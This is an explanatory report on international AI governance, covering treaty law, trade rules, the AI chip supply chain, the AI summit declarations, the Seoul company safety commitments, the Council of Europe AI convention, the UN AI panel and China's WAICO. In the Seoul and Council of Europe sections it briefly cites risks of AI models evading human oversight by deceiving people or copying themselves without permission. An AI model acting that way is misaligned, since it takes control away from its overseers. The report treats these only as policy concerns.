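# AI safety agreements between states, and how technology competition is changing treaties, alliances and trade deals

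## Treaties, alliances and trade rules, and why AI strains them

AI safety agreements between states commit governments, with varying legal force, to reducing the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Since 2023 governments have concluded a series of joint declarations, one treaty and several two-country arrangements on the subject. Over the same period the United States, China and their partners have competed over the chips, models and data behind AI, which has changed what governments ask of trading partners and military allies. Most of the resulting agreements take forms that diplomats developed for borders, tariffs and mutual defence long before AI.

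### Kinds of commitment

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union, that binds its parties under international law. Its title normally has no legal effect. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an "agreement", a "convention" or a "protocol" can be a treaty if it is in writing and governed by international law, and if its parties have the power to make treaties and meant to create legal rights and duties.

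A declaration is usually weaker. Governments often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations without accepting a legal duty, as they did in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The joint declarations on AI are political statements of this kind. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong. A declaration without legal force can also gain some later if states come to treat its contents as customary law, meaning rules that bind because states have long followed them as obligations. The United Nations gives the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Government departments often settle practical details in a memorandum of understanding, which is less formal and needs no ratification.

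Alliances and coalitions are groups of states that differ in what their members owe each other. Members of a defence alliance promise to help a member under attack. In the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, for instance, NATO's members agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. A coalition is a limited group of states that cooperate on one subject without such a pledge. Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, is one example. Coalitions often start from a declaration, which makes them quick to set up and easy to leave.

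### Signature, ratification and entry into force

States consent to most large treaties in stages. After negotiators adopt a text, a government's signature shows that it is willing to continue and entitles it to ratify later. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms, but from then on the state must do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

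A signatory formally accepts a treaty as binding by ratifying it. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home, often from a parliament, and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Where the treaty allows it, some states attach a reservation, a statement that exempts them from particular clauses.

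A treaty starts to operate when it enters into force. Treaties among many states commonly require a minimum number of ratifications first, and some also specify which kinds of state must be among them. Even then, the treaty binds only the states that have consented to be bound. A government can therefore have signed a treaty that is in force and still owe nothing under it beyond the duty not to undermine it, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many states the treaty binds.

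The process can be slow. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out these rules, dates from 1969 but took effect only in January 1980. A 1986 companion convention on treaties with international organisations was still not in force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

### Two rules of world trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Van den Bossche (2012), in *Principles of Non-Discrimination*, identifies two main rules against discrimination in WTO law.

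The most-favoured-nation rule requires each WTO member to treat the products of every other member at least as well as those of any other country (WTO, 1996). A member that cuts its tariff on one country's memory chips from 5% to 2% must therefore give all other members the same 2% rate. Small economies gain most, because they receive terms they lack the bargaining power to secure themselves. States wrote an unconditional version of the rule into the GATT after the Second World War, and METI, Japan's trade ministry, credits it with helping to stabilise world trade.

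The national treatment rule applies after goods have crossed the border. It forbids a country from treating foreign products worse than its own, for example by charging a higher sales tax on an imported server than on a domestic one. Free-trade areas may depart from the most-favoured-nation rule under certain conditions. A security exception also lets a member depart from either rule to protect its essential security interests.

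### The AI supply chain

In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Brackett (2026) defines the AI supply chain as the physical and virtual resources used to develop and deploy AI models. A few states dominate each step, and the dominant states vary from step to step.

China's strength in minerals lies mainly in refining. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's share of refined supply above 90% for gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths. Gallium is used in specialised chips, and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a survey for the US Geological Survey, attributes 99% of primary production to China. The gallium market is tiny, as the world produced about 900 tonnes in 2025 and the United States imported only about $15 million worth of the metal. But the United States has no primary production of its own, and China banned all gallium exports to it in December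 2024, then suspended the ban for one year in November 2025. Gallium costs around five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA's 2026 figures.

**Chipmaking machines.** China is the customer in this market. According to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), the United States supplies 47% of chipmaking equipment, Japan 26% and the EU 18%. Supply is most concentrated in extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells them, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The suppliers also depend on China. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and more than 40% of revenue at the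 Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron in fiscal 2025, so a Dutch or Japanese government that restricts sales to China costs its own industry revenue.

**Chips.** Different countries lead in chip design and manufacture. Evertiq reports that the United States accounts for 51% of chip design but only 10% of wafer fabrication, the stage at which factories turn designs into silicon. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, although its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. In the wider market for contract chipmaking, TSMC had 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast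 enough to keep them running. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of that market and the American firm Micron holds the rest, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026).

**Data centres** house the chips that provide compute, the calculation developers use to train and run models. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. This count treats a small server hall and a giant AI campus alike, so it understates China's position relative to Europe. Chip shipments are a better measure. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, shows that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself.

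**Models.** Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models released by the United States in 2025, 30 by China and 5 by South Korea. Rhodium Group counted 45 for the United States and 31 for China. These counts depend on what each compiler considers notable, and the difference in quality may matter more. Rhodium Group cites an index combining more than 50 tests, on which American models have set every new record since 2023 and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months.

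**Users.** No state dominates this last step, and China is strongest in models that anyone can download and run. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in 2025 and American models 31%. These figures from Rhodium Group are only a rough guide to use, because one user may download a model many times and the count leaves out closed models. Closed models, which people use through the developers' own services, include the most capable American ones.

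The United States leads in design, compute and the most capable models, but it depends on Taiwan for chip manufacturing, on the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking machines, on South Korea for memory and on China for minerals. Rhodium Group argues that only China has a credible path to being largely self-sufficient across the whole supply chain, though it remains far behind in advanced chips. Every other country's access to AI depends on its relations with other governments. This is a large part of why AI has entered trade talks and alliance politics, and why the most-favoured-nation rule has become awkward for governments that want to favour suppliers they trust.

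### Why AI strains the older instruments

Arms agreements usually name a class of weapon, and trade agreements usually treat goods as ordinary commerce, but a single AI model can be both a weapon and a commercial product. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, can find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered. A hospital could use this ability to repair its systems, and an attacker could use it to break into them. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically on cybersecurity, and the ability emerged as the model became more capable in general. An agreement limited to purpose-built cyberweapons would probably not have covered Mythos.

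Treaties bind states, but private firms build most AI. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes that Cold War treaties limited, so the signatories controlled the weapons. In AI, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. A government must therefore pass laws or reach agreements at home before it can keep its promises about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer publish the size of several of their largest models or of the datasets behind them, so a government without legal power to demand these figures could not report them to a treaty partner.

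The third difficulty is how fast AI changes. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, it would grow almost elevenfold during two years of negotiation, before any parliament had voted on ratification. A limit based on the largest models at the time of the talks could be outdated when it took effect. If Chinese developers stay three to fourteen months behind, two countries could have a capability by the end of the talks that only one had at the start.

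Treaty law offers some ways to move faster. Two states can agree that a treaty takes effect on signature, and parties can apply a treaty provisionally while ratification is pending. States can also set general aims in a framework treaty and add detailed protocols later, as they did for the ozone layer with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. These methods shorten the procedure but do not help much when governments disagree about what they want from an agreement.

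### Common safety and competitive advantage

Governments pursue two aims in agreements on AI, sometimes in the same document. One is common safety, which means preventing accidents and misuse that would harm everyone, whichever country built the system. The other is competitive advantage, or a technological lead over rivals. A rival's success affects the two aims differently. For example, people in the United States are safer if a Chinese laboratory protects a dangerous model from thieves, but the United States loses part of its lead if the same laboratory catches up with its American competitors.

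Mythos shows how common safety and national advantage can conflict. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has described China's position as "one-way transparency", meaning that the United States can see flaws in Chinese systems that China cannot find until its own models improve. A government concerned only with common safety would report those flaws so they could be fixed, since criminals could also exploit them if the model leaked, while one concerned only with advantage would keep them secret. Rhodium Group observes both motives. Fear of such models is pushing Washington and Beijing towards common rules on who may use them, but it is also strengthening American calls to restrict China's access to chips and compute, and China is ready to retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

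Some measures serve both safety and competition, which makes it hard to infer a government's motive from its official explanations. An official can defend a ban on chip sales as a way to slow a reckless developer, but the ban also protects the country's lead. A rough test of motive is whether the government would be glad to see its rival adopt the same measure. A state that tests its own models for dangerous abilities would usually welcome similar tests by its rival, but one that withholds chips does not want the rival to withhold gallium in return.

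## Declarations from the AI summits, the G7 and the G20

Most of what states have agreed about AI safety is in declarations, and the best known come from a series of summits that Britain started in 2023. The summit texts create no legal duties, but they show what wording each government was willing to endorse. The signatories and the wording have changed considerably in three years.

| Text | Endorsed by | China | UK | US |
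|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

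### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, concentrated on frontier models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of these models, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The risks it lists include deliberate misuse and problems of control, in which a model does not act as people intend. China and the United States both accepted this wording, and New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

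The commitments were much milder than the warning. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own safety policies, which they recognised might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. No government agreed to limit any model or to report to the others.

The Seoul summit six months later produced two texts. In the shorter one, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Ministers adopted the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), which contains the most specific account of danger in the series. They described models that could help non-state groups make or use chemical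 and biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

China joined neither Seoul text. Its representatives attended the summit and took part in the safety discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, adds that China did not rule out joining in future. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the Seoul ministers' list, so a country's absence is weak evidence that it objected.

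### Paris and New Delhi

France called its event the AI Action Summit. It drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to Paris, whereas Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. France also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment.

The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists priorities that include wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment. Signatories still wanted AI to be "safe", and they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits. But the word "risks" appears only once, in a promise to address threats to "information integrity". The statement mentions none of the dangers that ministers had described in Seoul and proposes no thresholds.

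Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government denied that it was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what Britain disagreed with in the text.

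The United States gave no official reasons for not signing the Paris declaration, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech also suggested a general dislike of regulation. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he told delegates, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had endorsed the Bletchley text but are also missing from the Paris list.

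The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The United States and Britain returned to the list a year later in New Delhi. The American return was surprising because the head of the US delegation, White House science and technology office director Michael Kratsios, had told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

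The declaration's wording helps explain the endorsement. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk" and "safety" never appear. Governments mostly "take note" of optional projects, such as a charter on access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of successful AI applications. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

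The summit declarations came to treat understanding AI's risks as less urgent. At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they agreed that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The texts suggest that more changed than the summits' names, which went from "safety" to "action" to "impact", although Kratsios doubted that the renaming was much more than cosmetic.

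The softer wording made it easier for rivals to agree. Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed the New Delhi text, which has about three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley text. The increase is therefore weak evidence of support for safety measures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants had hoped middle powers could gain more influence over AI, and that some left with mixed feelings.

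Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Safety has partly returned to the agenda. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as one of the event's two priorities, alongside prosperity and progress.

### The G7 code and the G20 statement

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, addressed companies directly. Its Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers that follow the code look for and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and protect them against theft. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders promised to help put the code into practice.

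The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a scheme in which companies voluntarily report how they follow the code. Outsiders can use these reports to compare what companies claim about themselves, but the reports alone cannot establish that those claims are true.

AI safety was still on the G7's agenda in 2026. The *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (UK Government, 2026), which ministers agreed in Paris on 29 May, covers four subjects: AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and children's safety online.

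The G20 is broader than the G7 and includes China. Its innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed a joint statement on 2 September 2026, which the UK Government published two days later as the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026). The ministers call on members "to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), issued under South Africa's presidency, acknowledged a need for global cooperation and mentioned both the benefits and the risks of AI.

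The 2026 statement also sets out three "Carolina Principles": invest in research, speed up the path to market, and govern new technology through existing sector rules where appropriate. New regulation should deal only with matters those rules cannot address. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* summarised this as a call to refrain from rules that would hinder innovation. The wording leaves more room for regulation than that, since ministers also accept "risk-based approaches" and want to protect people from risks. But they affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs", which differs sharply from the Seoul ministers' plan for governments to identify severe-risk thresholds.

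G20 members, including China and the United States, agreed to a statement on innovation, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). China accepted only part of a separate finance statement that raised concerns about trade imbalances. A clause on national sovereignty requires no concession from either power, because it leaves each free to regulate AI as it likes. Human oversight may return to the G20's agenda in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject.

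### Testing one promise

Most summit promises are too vague to test. An exception is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at Seoul. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit, so outsiders could check whether it had met the deadline.

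The commitments also specify what a framework must contain, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A company must define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and state what it will do if a model reaches one. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

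CSIS found that many signatories had complied by the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test and found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet at least part of the commitment.

More companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework by November 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists six that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

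Nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies (60%) had complied. Compliance was higher among the companies that matter most for frontier risk, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published by then.

It is harder to say how many of these frameworks resulted from the Seoul promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before Seoul, so the promise prompted at most nine of the twelve companies. The timing suggests it had some effect, since more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. But some of these companies might have published anyway, because lawmakers were moving towards similar requirements.

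A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found in the group would have scored 51%, so the difficulty of the task cannot fully explain the low scores.

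The weakest areas included some that the Seoul commitments directly address. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, although the signatories had promised to explain changes publicly.

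These scores call for some caution. The benchmark comes partly from earlier work by one of the study's authors, and a young industry will naturally do badly against standards that aviation developed over decades. The study also assessed only documents. A company may do more or less in practice than its documents say, and few outsiders have checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standard external audits exist and that published information is scarce.

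Companies also keep revising the documents. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its framework between February and May 2026 and has since adopted a fifth. Revision can improve a policy, and the Seoul text allows it, but an outsider who wants to hold a company to its commitments must first work out which version applied at the time.

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

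### Are declarations empty?

Critics can point out that ministers at Seoul hoped to propose severe-risk thresholds before Paris, but the Paris statement has none. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on existing multilateral commitments.

Defenders reply that summits create institutions that outlast them. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, Britain launched its AI safety institute and commissioned the first international scientific report on AI risk around the time of the Bletchley meeting. The summit gave ministers a deadline and an audience for both, though Britain could have founded the institute without the other 28 signatories.

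The summits also produced a shared vocabulary, though this result is less visible. The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the time. Six months later, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East used almost the same definition in the Seoul commitments. They also adopted a common structure for their policies, which specify how a company will respond if a model has a dangerous capability. The shared definition and structure make it possible to compare companies, and gave legislators a starting point.

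Two jurisdictions have since done so. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The state would find it hard to fine a company for continuing development if its framework said only that it "may consider" a pause.

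## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations bodies on AI

Governments have also tried more formal routes than summit declarations. The Council of Europe has drafted a treaty on AI and human rights, the United Nations has created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and China has persuaded 36 other states to sign an agreement founding an AI organisation in Shanghai. By late 2026 only the UN bodies had begun work. The Council of Europe treaty has one of the five ratifications it needs, and no state is reported to have ratified the Shanghai agreement.

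### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states. It is separate from the European Union, although its members include all 27 EU countries. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature, the first binding international treaty dedicated to governing AI.

The treaty's aim, set out in Article 1, is for activities throughout an AI system's life to be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must pass laws or take other measures to put the treaty into effect, and may set stricter ones where harm is more likely or more severe. Because these duties fall on states, a company that misused AI would break a party's national law rather than the treaty.

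Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require tests before first use and after major changes. Each party must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though the treaty itself does not ban any.

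Article 14 deals with people whose rights an AI system has violated. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide on housing benefit and wrongly refuses a family. The city would have to keep records on the system, and the family should receive enough information to contest the decision and have an authority to complain to. Article 15 also requires parties to seek to ensure that, where the context calls for it, people know they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.

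These duties are weaker than they appear. Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already require them. Many articles let a government "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state with suitable laws may not need new ones. This flexibility lets one text suit countries with very different legal systems, but two parties could comply and still give their citizens quite different protection.

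### The choice over private companies

Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private firms acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks of all other private AI activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

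The treaty applies in full when a police force hires a company to run face recognition, whichever option the country has chosen. If a bank uses AI to reject loan applications, the customer's protection depends on that choice. A government that takes the second option might rely on existing consumer law and argue that this is appropriate, but it could not use the option to reduce its existing human rights obligations.

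Three signatories have declared how they will cover companies under the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI in the EU. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify to declare their choice.

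The treaty will probably change little inside the EU. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a global baseline and the AI Act as a higher standard. The treaty could matter more in countries that have no general AI law, but those countries can also choose the looser option for companies.

### Security, defence and unreleased systems

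The treaty treats national security and national defence differently. Parties need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, so that condition does not apply there. An intelligence agency could therefore search intercepted messages with AI without doing the treaty's risk assessments, but its government would have accepted that the search must respect human rights. The treaty would not cover an army's targeting software. Because the treaty does not define national security, governments have considerable room to decide what qualifies.

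Another exclusion matters more for frontier models. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a dangerous model would probably be outside the treaty until release. But some of the dangers that ministers described at Seoul, such as a model copying itself without permission, could arise before then. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about serious risks, including those that emerge in research.

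The treaty also has no rules specific to frontier models and no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A lawyer could argue that a model able to help make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, and that parties must therefore manage the risk under Article 16. That reading is plausible, but little in the text would refute a government that disagreed.

### How parties are monitored

Each party to the treaty must set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, and give it the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Each party must also report what it has done about public and private uses of AI to a Conference of the Parties, in which all parties have representatives. The first report is due within two years of joining, and further reports are due periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and propose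 amendments, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

The treaty gives the Conference no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. People in Council of Europe member states can still take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights. A party can leave the treaty by giving notice, which takes effect three to four months later.

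The treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government cannot legislate for their regions. The choice over private companies largely serves the purpose that reservations serve in other treaties, since it lets governments with different views on regulation sign the same text.

### Entry into force

The treaty is not yet in force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May.

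The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, including three from member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The remaining five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

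For example, if Norway, Switzerland, Canada and Japan all ratified, the treaty would have five ratifications but only two from member states, so it would not enter into force. If Iceland then ratified, both conditions would be met, and the treaty would take effect on the first day of the month after three more months had passed. If Iceland ratified on 15 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May 2027, and the first parties' reports would be due by May 2029.

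The EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the treaty into force by themselves. It would still cover a large market, because the EU's agreements also bind its member countries, none of which has signed separately. But it would not bind the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The United States signed the treaty in 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified it. Ratification would normally need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the present administration opposes global governance of AI.

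### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has chosen to inform governments about AI without trying to set binding rules for them. Its two new AI bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly approved in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. The Assembly set the bodies' terms of reference in Resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. Under the resolution, they produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. They have no power to demand information from companies, so they depend on what developers choose to disclose about unreleased models.

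The Secretary-General selects candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel.

The Assembly appointed the first 40 members of the panel, whose reports are not binding, in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate argued that the panel overreached the UN's mandate, although two of its members are American. The margin somewhat overstates support, as about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

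The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where the panel presents its report and governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the resolution schedules the next for New York in 2027. The two co-chairs of each session write a summary, which governments do not negotiate line by line. The Geneva meeting could therefore record disagreements openly, but it could not commit anyone to act.

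Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that "little of real substance" has happened at the UN on regulating AI, that the new bodies cannot lead to binding rules, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. This fairly describes the bodies' legal powers, but the panel could still be useful if governments that distrust each other's experts accept its findings. The Bletchley summit's *International AI Safety Report* already does similar scientific work. The UN panel's advantage is that all UN members had a say in appointing it, including many that were never invited to Bletchley Park.

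### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, alongside a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), WAICO aims to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

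The 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, counts 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). No G7 country has signed, nor has India or South Korea. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories cover nearly half of the world's land and people, but notes that most have limited technological capabilities.

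China calls the original signatories "founding members", but the agreement enters into force only after three ratifications. It is legally a treaty, although its main effect is to create an organisation, WAICO. According to Magliveras, its purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching members that need AI services with members that supply them, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these expressly empowers it to impose safety rules, though Magliveras thinks it could produce binding principles without a further treaty.

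A Council of all members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council aims for consensus, but if it can't reach one, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two thirds of all members attend. If all 37 signatories joined, 25 would have to attend, and 17 votes could be enough. China would have no veto under this rule. Its influence would more likely come from hosting the organisation, supplying technology and helping to pay for it.

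WAICO's low threshold for entry into force could cause problems early on. If it had only three members, two could hold a meeting and take decisions for the whole organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement, and that its future would be in doubt if few other states ratified.

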